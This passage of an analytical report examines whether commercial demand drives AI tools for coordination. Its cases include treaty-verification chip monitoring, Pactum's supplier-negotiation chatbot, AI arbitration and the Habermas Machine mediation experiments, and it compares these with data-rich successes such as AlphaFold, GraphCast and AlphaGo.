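If 1 per cent of a country's chips were used in the forbidden training run, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or a million. But the formula doesn't cover chips missing from the register, so a country that trained its model entirely on smuggled chips would pass every inspection. Tracking chip sales therefore matters at least as much as the software.

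Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent verification methods, to avoid depending on a single one. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat every method in use. However, engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices, and Baker and colleagues warned that the system would need protection against abuse by whoever ran it.

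Some of this work has commercial uses, since cloud companies also want to prove to customers that nobody has tampered with their chips. But ordinary customers generally trust the chip's manufacturer, whereas a Chinese inspector might not trust an American chip's reports about itself, and an American inspector might not trust a Chinese chip's. A device that both governments trust is needed only for treaties, and it has almost no buyers today.

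### New requests in 2026

Two events in 2026 gave developers more reason to expect buyers. In July, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to pace AI development. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI.

Neither is economic demand, because a developer needs somebody to commit money before it can hire engineers. The budgets of the IAEA and the CTBTO can't show whether money followed, because their members had already settled the 2026 figures and neither agency is responsible for checking AI. Any new spending would have to appear elsewhere, such as in national budgets.

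Governments already fund the oversight of AI at home. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that the EU set aside €1 billion for implementing and enforcing its AI Act, and that in 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI safety institute. Those sums are comparable to the budgets of the nuclear agencies. But a domestic regulator can often order a company to cooperate, while a treaty inspector can do only what the inspected country has agreed to, so tools built for the regulator may be of limited use to the inspector.

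Developers of verification tools also have to know what a treaty would forbid. Checking a limit on the size of training runs takes different evidence from checking that companies test models before releasing them. Two governments can talk for years without choosing between such rules. Each may be reluctant to choose a rule it can't check, and developers are reluctant to build the tools for checking it until the governments have decided.

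### Politics or technology

Chatham House argues that better tools would not remove the main obstacles. It says the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies by treaty, because it hosts many of the largest ones and can regulate them itself. It also says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to the training process or to confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, and that international institutions are too weak to force an agreement. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. It wrote that competition had stalled talks on global AI governance. The September announcement partly contradicts that, although a dialogue is still far from a treaty.

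Technology might help overcome China's objection, but it would not give the United States a reason to want a treaty. According to Chatham House, China objects to a particular kind of check. A device that confirmed the size of a training run without revealing the model might address that objection.

A simple example shows when verification can change what a government will accept. Suppose a government values an unrestricted race at 0 and a treaty that both sides keep at 4. If it keeps the treaty while its rival cheats without being caught, it loses 10. With q as the chance of undetected cheating, signing is worth

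4 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 4 − 14q

The government should sign if q is below about 29 per cent. At 40 per cent, the treaty is worth −1.6, so the government should refuse. If a better tool cuts q to 20 per cent, the treaty is worth 1.2 and the government should sign, although its attitude to its rival hasn't changed. But if the government expects to win the race and values winning at 5, even perfect verification won't persuade it, because a treaty that everyone keeps is worth only 4.

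Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Artificial general intelligence means AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important tasks. In their model, two countries choose between developing it at a normal pace and rushing, which leaves fewer resources for reducing risk. When the perceived benefits of being first outweigh the perceived risks, both tend to rush. When the risks look larger, they may still rush, but cooperation becomes more stable. They can get stuck in a race that neither can leave alone without losing out, even though both would gain by slowing down together.

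Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incentives will keep favouring speed until countries can coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the dangers. That only partly supports investing in verification, because inspections can show a government what its rival is doing but not that AGI is dangerous enough to justify a treaty.

If verification does make some treaties acceptable, new tools could be more useful than present budgets suggest. The IAEA buys equipment to enforce existing agreements, and it has no reason to buy equipment for an agreement that governments would sign only if the equipment already worked.

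The history of nuclear testing offers some support for both sides. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, because seismologists had trouble telling small explosions from earthquakes. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Governments then spent heavily on seismology, and in 1996 they opened a treaty for signature that banned all nuclear explosions. Better detection made that treaty easier to accept, although the end of the Cold War probably mattered too. The CTBTO has spent thirty years building a detection system for the treaty, but it still can't take effect until several more countries ratify it, including the United States and China, which have only signed it.

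## Mediation and negotiation: paid for in business, seldom in politics

Treaty verification has a handful of buyers, but almost every company has to negotiate. A large retailer agrees prices, delivery dates and payment terms with thousands of suppliers, and an online marketplace settles disputes between strangers. At least one kind of coordination tool, software that helps people reach agreements, therefore has paying customers. But the market may be small, and its products may be of little use to a peace mediator.

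### Bargaining with Walmart's suppliers

Pactum, which three Estonians founded in 2019, sells software that negotiates contracts for big companies. The company began with suppliers too small to be worth a human buyer's time. *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) describes how the software works. The customer's staff first enter the terms they want, the terms they would trade for others and the limits they won't cross. A chatbot then asks the supplier questions to learn its priorities, and looks for the deal that is best for the customer and still acceptable to the supplier.

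Both sides can gain if they care about different things. Suppose paying a supplier a month earlier would cost Walmart $400 but save the supplier, which borrows at a high interest rate, $1,000. If the supplier cuts its price by $700 in return, each side is $300 better off. A buyer who haggled only over price would miss this deal.

Walmart first tried the chatbot in Canada, on suppliers of things it uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports that 64 per cent of the suppliers reached an agreement, against a target of 20 per cent, and that reaching one took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5 per cent and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After it expanded the trial to the United States, Chile and South Africa, 68 per cent of suppliers agreed and the savings rose to 3 per cent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement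 in the Age of Automation* gives Walmart's average savings as 7 to 10 per cent, which is high compared with the 1 to 7 per cent that Pactum says its customers typically save.

None of these figures compares the chatbot with a skilled human negotiator. Walmart used to offer its smallest suppliers standard terms without negotiation, so the savings mostly show that bargaining is better for Walmart than not bargaining. Pactum says that 82 per cent of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its software to a person, but many small suppliers had never had a person at Walmart to negotiate with. Some of the savings come at the suppliers' expense, because waiting longer for payment costs them money. In return, some suppliers got better termination terms or the chance of more business.

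Pactum can charge for its work because the savings show up in the customer's accounts. Under one of its 2021 price plans, Pactum took 25 per cent of the customer's first-year gains, including an annual licence fee of $120,000. A customer that saved 3 per cent on $40 million of contracts would gain $1.2 million, pay Pactum $300,000 and keep $900,000.

The business is growing but small. Estonian World's *Estonian AI firm Pactum secures $54M in a funding round* puts Pactum's total funding at just over $109 million by June 2025. By then Isomorphic Labs had raised $600 million, about five and a half times as much. Pactum says more than 50 large companies now manage $55 billion of spending through its software, and Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Walmart uses it at scale to negotiate payment terms and discounts. Regia's *Pactum AI OÜ*, an entry in an Estonian company register, shows turnover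 of €11.3 million over the latest four quarters. That is less than the International Atomic Energy Agency spends on information analysis, though the figure may leave out sales by other parts of the group.

### Disputes over parcels and buildings

Online marketplaces began automating disputes long before Pactum existed. If an eBay buyer says a parcel never arrived, the system collects both sides' accounts, suggests a standard remedy such as a refund, and brings in eBay's staff only if that fails. Colin Rule, who ran the system in its early years, has said that it handled about 60 million disputes a year and settled about 90 per cent of them without staff. Those figures are roughly a decade old, and most of the disputes are simple. According to *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025), AI in online dispute resolution now also analyses the outcomes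 of similar cases and drafts joint agreements.

The European Union opened a public website for consumer disputes in 2016 and closed it in July 2025. The European Commission found that only about 200 cases a year reached a dispute-resolution body through the site, because most traders ignored the complaints. eBay can refund a buyer and suspend a seller, whereas the EU's site could only invite the trader to take part. This probably mattered far more than any difference in software.

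In arbitration, the two sides agree in advance to accept a third party's decision. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs arbitrations for businesses, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, without a hearing. The system reads both sides' submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts a decision (Gorer, 2026, *AI Arbitration*). A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and issues the final award.

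The American Arbitration Association (2025) advertised that its AI arbitrator would cut costs by at least 35 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent. It published these figures in October, before the launch, so they can't come from awards issued by the finished service. By March 2026, the AI arbitrator had still not issued an award, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Both parties have to agree to use it, and a party that expects to lose may be slow to agree. The association planned to extend the service to other kinds of case later in 2026.

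### How the Habermas Machine works

Unlike Pactum's software, which works for one side, a mediator has to be neutral. It can suggest a decision but, unlike an arbitrator, can't impose one. Google DeepMind paid for the best-known test of an AI mediator from its research budget, with no customer waiting to buy the result. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that people who debate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree.

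The system writes a statement that a small group, usually of five people, can endorse:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program counts the predicted rankings as votes and picks the winning drafts.
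5. The group ranks those drafts, and each person privately criticises the winner.
6. The program uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group votes again.

The method of counting votes matters because a language model often drafts several statements that are nearly the same. Suppose three of the five people prefer any version of statement A to statement B, and the model writes three versions of A. If each person voted for one draft, those three people could each choose a different version of A, and B would win with two votes. The Habermas Machine instead compares the drafts in pairs. Each version of A beats B by three votes to two, so a version of A wins.

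According to a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The essay also notes that if the second model is worse at predicting the views of people who write in non-standard English, for example, the election will be unfair to them even if the program counts the votes correctly.

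### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. These mediators received training and a generous bonus each time the group preferred their statement. The other five people saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

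The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. A separate group of 155 raters found them clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

This result doesn't show that the system is superhuman as defined at the start, because the mediators were amateurs. They also wrote only one statement for each question and couldn't revise it after criticism. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale. The machine writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes, and a newer model could in theory read a thousand opinions at once.

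The process also brought people's opinions closer together. The researchers subtracted the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. In three sets of groups, the average score rose by about eight points. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't move closer to agreement. But opinions also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than the AI.

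The minority had some influence on the result. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29 per cent on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after the criticisms. Tessler and colleagues then tried the system with a representative sample of 200 people, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. They found some evidence that opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine, including prisons and asylum, but views on Brexit didn't change.

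Nobody in these experiments had to give anything up or keep a promise. In a real negotiation, people exaggerate their demands and hide what they would accept. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, so people gain less by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but they could still misstate their preferences. The system also can't check facts. Tessler and colleagues suggested contract negotiations and conflict resolution as possible uses, but didn't test either.

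### Research since 2024

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared AI and human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers. With an AI mediator, 26 of 55 disputes (47 per cent) ended without a deal, compared with 29 of 50 (58 per cent) with a human. If the type of mediator made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 27 per cent of the time. The evidence on emotions was stronger, as sellers expressed significantly less negative feeling after the AI mediator's messages but not after the human's.

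Working across cultures may be harder. In *CC-Mediation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,661 dialogues about cultural conflicts. The models tended to step in at a particular point in the conversation, whatever people were saying. They also gave poor advice even though they had the relevant cultural knowledge. Diplomats would need a mediator that steps in at the right time and gives good advice.

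Critics also question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted people to steer debate towards consensus, so a machine trained to maximise endorsement may undermine the debate he had in mind. Tessler and colleagues had replied to a similar worry in their paper, saying that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

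Another project, *Habermolt* (2026), proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf to save them time. It points out that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

### What peace mediators use

In January 2020, the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA) set up an Innovation Cell to try out new technology. Its main AI tool for consulting the public comes from Remesh, an American company that also sells its platform for market research. Participants answer questions in their own words and react to each other's answers, and the software shows where they agree and disagree. DPPA says senior officials can use it to consult up to 1,000 people at a time. The Innovation Cell also trains UN staff to use general-purpose AI to analyse conflicts and prepare briefings.

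The Finnish peace organisation CMI (2026) reports that the UN has adapted Remesh's platform for more than 20 settings, including Afghanistan and Guatemala. In Yemen in 2020, the UN envoy's office used it to ask hundreds of people about a ceasefire and the peace process. A mediator can learn from these consultations what the public might accept, but still has to bargain with the people who command the armies. How much the UN or other peace mediators spend on such tools is unclear.

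*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used Remesh-style dialogues and language models to draft joint statements, including demands to world leaders. They did this between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, and at least 84 per cent of the participants on each side agreed with the final statements. That is impressive in wartime, but the participants already worked for peace, and none of them had the power to carry out what they had agreed.

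### Will the market build these tools anyway?

In an online discussion of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's paper, a commenter argued that businesses would pay for most coordination tools by default. Negotiation software, for instance, would be valuable for mergers and other corporate deals. The commenter suggested that about 5 per cent of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up useful AI applications, compared with the paper's 30 per cent. Most of that effort, in the commenter's view, should go into automating AI safety research, which companies have less reason to fund.

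One of the paper's two authors replied that these tools would eventually find a market, but that the point was to have them sooner, even if only slightly. The author also doubted that they would be among the most profitable products, especially the specialised versions that matter most, and added that the commenter's argument applied equally to safety research, since whoever is winning the race to build advanced AI will want that research too.

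The commenter was right that the market would produce negotiation tools without help from charities, as Pactum had been selling one for years. But Pactum's small size and early work support the reply. It started with thousands of routine contracts rather than with mergers, which are rare, secret and complicated, much like treaties. Its largest deal by June 2025 was worth just under $100 million, which is small for a merger.

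It is harder to say how long commercial tools take to reach politics. The UN was using Remesh's platform by 2020 because asking a large group of people what they think is much the same task in business and in politics. Tools for tasks that differ more could take much longer.

### Which skills carry over

Bargaining with suppliers and bargaining between governments differ in several ways that matter to a developer:

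| | Supplier contracts | Treaties and peace talks |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Thousands of similar deals | Few talks, each different |
| Issues | Mostly price, payment, delivery and termination | Often dozens, some of which nobody can price, such as control of a holy site |
| Enforcement | Courts, or a marketplace that can refund the buyer | Mostly the parties themselves |
| Data | Records of each deal and how it turned out | Confidential notes, and results that may take decades |
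| Trust in the tool | One side chooses it, and the other can refuse the deal | Both sides must trust it with their secrets |

The ability to search for good packages should carry over best. With ten issues and three options for each, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible agreements, far more than negotiators can discuss. A program given each side's priorities could quickly find the packages that both sides prefer to the current offer. Governments might provide only rough priorities, but even with those the program could find trades that tired negotiators had missed.

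Governments could also set fixed limits on negotiation software, as companies do for their procurement chatbots. MIT Sloan Management Review says these chatbots produce predictable results. A foreign minister would want the same predictability before letting software suggest a concession.

Pactum's software learns from thousands of negotiations which offers small suppliers accept. That skill probably won't transfer to political negotiations, because knowing what suppliers accept is little help in predicting what a rebel commander would accept. Developers could have AI systems practise on each other, but a system playing the commander might behave nothing like a real commander.

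Commercial negotiation tools also rely on courts to enforce the deal. If Walmart doesn't pay, the supplier can sue. A government that fears its rival will break a treaty may refuse even excellent terms, so better negotiation software would help it most where inspectors can check that both sides comply.

Trust may be the hardest problem, because the market has given developers little practice in solving it. Pactum's customers want software that serves their own interests, and the supplier knows that the chatbot represents the customer. Two hostile governments would each need proof that a shared mediator wasn't favouring the other side or passing secrets to it. Companies sometimes need a neutral go-between too, such as when two competitors discuss a merger, but they can usually hire a bank or a law firm that both could sue for a leak.

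## What else decides: data, clear measures and general-purpose models

Peace mediators have little money to spend on AI. There is also no large public collection of past peace talks for a system to learn from, and experts disagree about what makes a good settlement. The lack of money could explain why nobody has built a superhuman mediator, but so could the lack of data and of an agreed measure of success. A few well-known systems show how far developers can get without demand when they have plenty of data and a clear score.

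### A public archive and a public contest

AlphaFold, the series of systems behind Isomorphic's drug-design engine, learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank. Scientists set up this archive in 1971 to share protein structures they had determined by experiment. Contributions were voluntary at first, according to Berman and Burley in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*. In the 1980s some scientists petitioned for a rule that anyone publishing a structure must also deposit it in the archive, and most journals eventually adopted it. The archive had 10,000 structures by 1999, 100,000 by 2014 and more than 230,000 by early 2025.

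Working out one structure can take a laboratory months or years. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a page from the archive's US centre, assumes an average cost of $100,000. At that rate, repeating the work behind the 214,070 structures in the archive in 2023 would cost about $21 billion. Running the archive costs far less. The US centre had about $7.5 million of federal money in 2023 to check, store and distribute structures. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, called public data "essential" to the system in a statement quoted by BioRN.

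The archive supplied the examples, and a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) scored the predictions. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have collected structures that laboratories have just solved or are about to solve. They publish only the amino-acid sequences, and research groups typically have three weeks to predict the shapes, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Contestants can't look up the answers because the laboratories haven't released them.

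The main score is the average of four percentages. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines them as the shares of a protein's main carbon atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom. If a prediction gets 70 per cent of the atoms within 1 ångström, 90 per cent within 2, 96 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores 89.

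In the 2020 CASP assessment, AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4, which is about as accurate as experiments. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best entries were below 60, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. One assessor, who knew the entrant only as group 427, said that it had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that the system was just as accurate on a large set of structures that laboratories deposited after its training data ended, which makes cheating hard to believe. This measurement costs very little. The US National Institutes of Health gave CASP $638,990 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

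DeepMind seems to have chosen protein structure prediction partly because results could be scored. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told *Scientific American* that the company wanted a problem where it could show cleanly whether it had succeeded. The magazine's article, *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, adds that AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue. Hassabis's decision to give it away reportedly caused friction inside the company.

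Commercial interest had more influence once the system worked. DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's trained model to itself, and its head of AI science said it had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's wish to pursue drug discovery, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Drug companies didn't want to depend on Google, so they have helped fund OpenFold, a project co-founded in 2021 by the Columbia biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi to build free equivalents of AlphaFold. By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* reports that some members went to Isomorphic and others to Gemini, Google's general-purpose model.

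### What drug companies want most

In the CASP contest, predictions seem to be less accurate for the problems drug companies care about most, which suggests that demand is not the main influence. Predictions for single proteins became very accurate in 2020 and hardly improved between 2022 and 2024, probably because they had little room left to improve, as *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* suggests. Drug companies care more about how an antibody binds its target, or how a small molecule fits inside a protein. CASP (2026) lists antibodies and other immune complexes as a major area of failure, and says predictions for small molecules often fell short of experiments, especially where few similar structures existed.

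These harder tasks were part of the same contest, so the lack of a score can't explain the difference. Either the tasks are harder in themselves or the systems have seen too few examples. An experiment reported by Inc. Russia in September 2026 suggests that examples matter a lot. Five drug companies gave OpenFold3 further training on 20,167 of their private structures, without showing them to one another. Its predictions were then highly accurate in more than half of 1,056 test cases, up from about a third. Other scientists have yet to review the work, and outsiders can't freely test the model. But the experiment supports the suspicion that access to private data could give Isomorphic a lasting lead.

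It also makes demand and data harder to treat as rival explanations. The companies had collected those structures because they hoped to sell drugs, so demand produced this data, but they kept most of it from other researchers. One participant guessed that the public archive has only about 10,000 structures of this kind, half as many as the companies used.

### Weather and Go

Weather forecasters also have decades of public records. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments largely fund, combines old observations with a physics model to estimate past weather hour by hour across the globe. Google DeepMind trained a system called GraphCast on 39 years of these records. GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead, then repeats the process using its own predictions until it has forecast ten days.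 In 2023 its developers reported in *Science* that it beat the Centre's best conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single machine.

Nobody has to design a test for weather forecasts, because they can be checked against the actual weather a few days later. The European Centre put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025, alongside its physics model. Airlines, insurers and energy traders pay for forecasts, so there is commercial demand, but public weather services are the main users, and none of them had ordered GraphCast. AI forecasts also depend on public agencies, because they usually start from an agency's estimate of the current weather.

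AlphaGo had no customers. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. It had first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. A program that learns this way can generate as much data as its computing time allows, and the rules of Go give every game a clear result.

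Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, AlphaFold and GraphCast, although no customer had ordered them. Its parent company earns most of its revenue from advertising, so the market for predicting clicks helped to fund all three systems, but commercial demand didn't determine which problems the laboratory worked on.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main cases by whether private buyers or investors were ready to pay for a capability before it existed, and by how good the data and the measure of performance were.

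| | Good data and a clear score | Poor data or no clear score |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong demand** | Short-term trading and choosing advertisements: machines do nearly all the work | Designing medicines that work in patients: investors have put in billions, but no regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by November 2026 |
| **Weak demand** | Single-protein structures, Go and (with more demand than the other two) weather: AI matched or passed the best previous standard | Peace mediation and foreign-policy advice: no system has shown that it is better than experts |

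So far, AI has succeeded where it had data and a clear measure of success, with or without commercial demand, and hasn't succeeded where it lacked them. Data and a clear measure therefore seem more important than demand for reaching the highest level of performance. AlphaFold2 and AlphaGo didn't need a buyer. Demand hasn't been enough to produce AI-designed medicines, for which each trial takes years and yields a single result.

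Six or seven cases can't prove much, though, and these are famous because they worked. There may be many unprofitable tasks with good data and a clear score that remain unknown because no researcher has tried them. A market can support work on hundreds of dull problems that a laboratory seeking prestige would pass over for a few striking ones. Demand also keeps the work going. Trading firms still pay for better forecasts even though their machines overtook human traders long ago, whereas DeepMind moved on from AlphaFold once it had largely met its goal.

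The nuclear agency's program for spotting casks of spent fuel is an intermediate case. Its developers had few labelled images and one main customer. They still produced a useful tool, but nobody has shown that it is superhuman.

### Why diplomacy is hard to diagnose

Diplomacy has few buyers, little usable data and no agreed score, so its lack of superhuman systems could be due to weak demand or to the difficulty of training and measuring them. The lack of a score may be the hardest of these problems to fix. If two countries sign a treaty and no war follows, the treaty may have prevented one, or neither country may have wanted to fight. AlphaGo could replay a position to see whether a different move worked better, but nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis to test different advice to President Kennedy.

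To separate the effect of demand from the effects of data and clear measures, researchers would need a negotiating task with good data and a clear score but no buyers. The board game Diplomacy comes close. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and their promises aren't binding. Meta had records of about 40,000 online games, with about 13 million messages. In 2022 it reported that its system, Cicero, had played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

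Cicero suggests that researchers can build a strong negotiator without a customer if they have enough examples and a clear way to score results. But Cicero wasn't superhuman, and the game it played, Diplomacy, has winners and losers, so the skills that win it may be wrong for a peace settlement that both sides have to live with.

Nobody has tested whether strong demand could overcome poor data, for example by having foreign ministries offer billions for a superhuman mediator. The ministries might get nothing, or the money might solve the data problem. They could pay retired negotiators to hold thousands of practice talks, much as drug companies paid laboratories to find the structures they needed. If that would produce enough data, then the data are lacking partly because there is too little demand for such a system.

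### Who pays for a good test

The same goes for missing tests. A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a valid benchmark is a public good, because any number of people can rely on it at once and its maker can't easily charge them. Let V be what the benchmark is worth to everyone, C the cost of making it, and α (alpha) the share of V that its maker can collect. Society does best by maximising V − C, but a private maker maximises αV − C and so spends too little.

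The shortfall can be much larger than α suggests. Suppose that spending I million dollars on a benchmark makes it worth a total of 20√I million dollars to society. Society should keep spending until the last dollar adds just one dollar of value, which happens at $100 million. A maker who collects 10 per cent of the value would stop at $1 million, which is 1 per cent of the right amount.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A question is most informative about the best systems when its difficulty is close to what they can manage, so questions become useless as AI improves, or sooner if the answers leak into training data. Writing harder replacements requires rarer experts. Esposito and Zhang support this with pay records from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI. On the hardest and most specialised tasks, people earned 35 to 50 per cent more per hour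 than in their main jobs. These figures come from one company's platform and measure the cost of expert time, not the value of a better benchmark.

CASP largely escapes this problem because laboratories keep solving new structures for their own reasons, which gives the organisers new questions with unpublished answers. Weather forecasters get a new test every day. The nearest equivalent in diplomacy would be to ask systems for forecasts, such as whether a ceasefire will last six months, and wait for the outcome. That would give a clear score for predicting events, but not for bringing about an agreement. A benchmark for mediation would need experts to write scenarios, agree on how to mark the answers, and replace the scenarios as systems improved.

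Esposito and Zhang also worry about who designs benchmarks, because a company can gain by steering a popular test towards what its own system does well. Governments would have a similar reason to influence a mediation benchmark. If a country expected the test to affect which mediator both sides in a dispute used, it would want a say in what counted as a fair outcome.

### One large cost, many users

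A company that builds a narrow system has to recover the whole cost from one kind of customer. With a general-purpose model, the cost of the original training is spread over everyone who uses it, whether they write software, advertisements or peace proposals. Let F be the cost of the general model, a the cost of adapting it to one use, and R the money available for that use. Someone starting from nothing needs

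R > F + a

but once other customers have paid for the model, it is enough that

R > a

Ricursive Intelligence, the start-up that hopes to automate chip design, says in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* that it spent $32 million developing a language model from scratch, including experiments. The money came from investors interested in chips, but the company has released the trained model for anyone to download. Suppose a peace charity has $500,000 and could adapt Ripple to mediation for $300,000. It could never have raised $32 million, but it can afford the adaptation and has $200,000 left to run the tool.

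General-purpose models are the biggest difficulty for the claim that commercial demand decides which narrow systems get built. The State Department's chatbot and the Habermas Machine were both built on language models, so neither needed a market for diplomacy or deliberation large enough to pay for such a model. Mediators' small budgets matter less when adapting an existing model costs less.

But adapting a general model also requires examples and a test. In 2023 the chip maker Nvidia trained small general models further on its own design files and documents. The resulting models matched or beat a general model five times their size on tasks such as answering engineers' questions, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Nvidia could do this because it owned decades of relevant records, whereas a mediator's most useful records are usually confidential, and the people in them may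 still be in dispute.

### Where general models catch up

A general model can quickly overtake specialised ones, as happened in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They solved four of the six problems, but people first had to translate the questions into a formal language, and some solutions took days. In 2025 a version of Gemini solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. The problems differed between the two years, and Gemini had received extra training on mathematics, but it started as a general-purpose model.

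The leading systems for predicting protein structure are still specialised. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at the CASP meeting in Rome in late November 2026, including one for immune complexes, according to the Xinhua reporters 毛 and 杨 (2026) in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several structure predictors side by side and picks the most promising result. The news came from the team's own supercomputing centre, and a first place doesn't show how accurate the predictions were. A general model can run such a program for a biologist, but the specialised program still makes the prediction.

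One likely reason for the difference is that people write mathematics in words and symbols, which language models are trained on in enormous quantities, while a protein's shape is a set of positions in space. Mediation mostly consists of words, so general models should suit it well in that respect. But nobody can check a peace proposal as reliably as a mathematician can check a proof.

### How demand comes back

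The company that trains a general model also has to decide what to train it to do well. In recent years, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Google also used for AlphaChip. Somebody has to build and pay for each kind of training task, and developers have good reason to start with the kinds of work that customers will pay for.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark explicitly selects work by its economic value. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5 per cent of the American economy. Within each sector, they considered occupations where at least 60 per cent of the work is digital and chose those with the highest total pay. The resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each taking about seven hours on average.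 For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

Diplomacy is probably too small an occupation to make this list. Of the five government occupations that Patwardhan and colleagues chose, recreation workers have the lowest total pay, at $11.5 billion, while 20,000 diplomats earning $150,000 each would make $3 billion in total. The first version also leaves out tasks that involve communication between people, which would exclude most of a negotiator's job. The researchers plan to make later versions more interactive, but choosing occupations by total pay would still favour large ones.

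GDPval tests models rather than training them, but companies like to report progress on tests they have published. Earlier in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert 47.6 per cent of the time. By December, OpenAI was reporting 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2. Nothing comparable tracks progress in mediation, so a company could make its model a worse mediator without noticing.

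Spending on training follows a similar pattern. A *training environment* is a simulated workplace, such as a code library with faults to repair, where a model can practise and a program can mark its work. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. A month later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models for training its systems. Retired ambassadors might do similar work for similar pay, but an AI company would have trouble selling the result. The professionals in micro1's records work in law, medicine, engineering and finance, all fields with plenty of customers.

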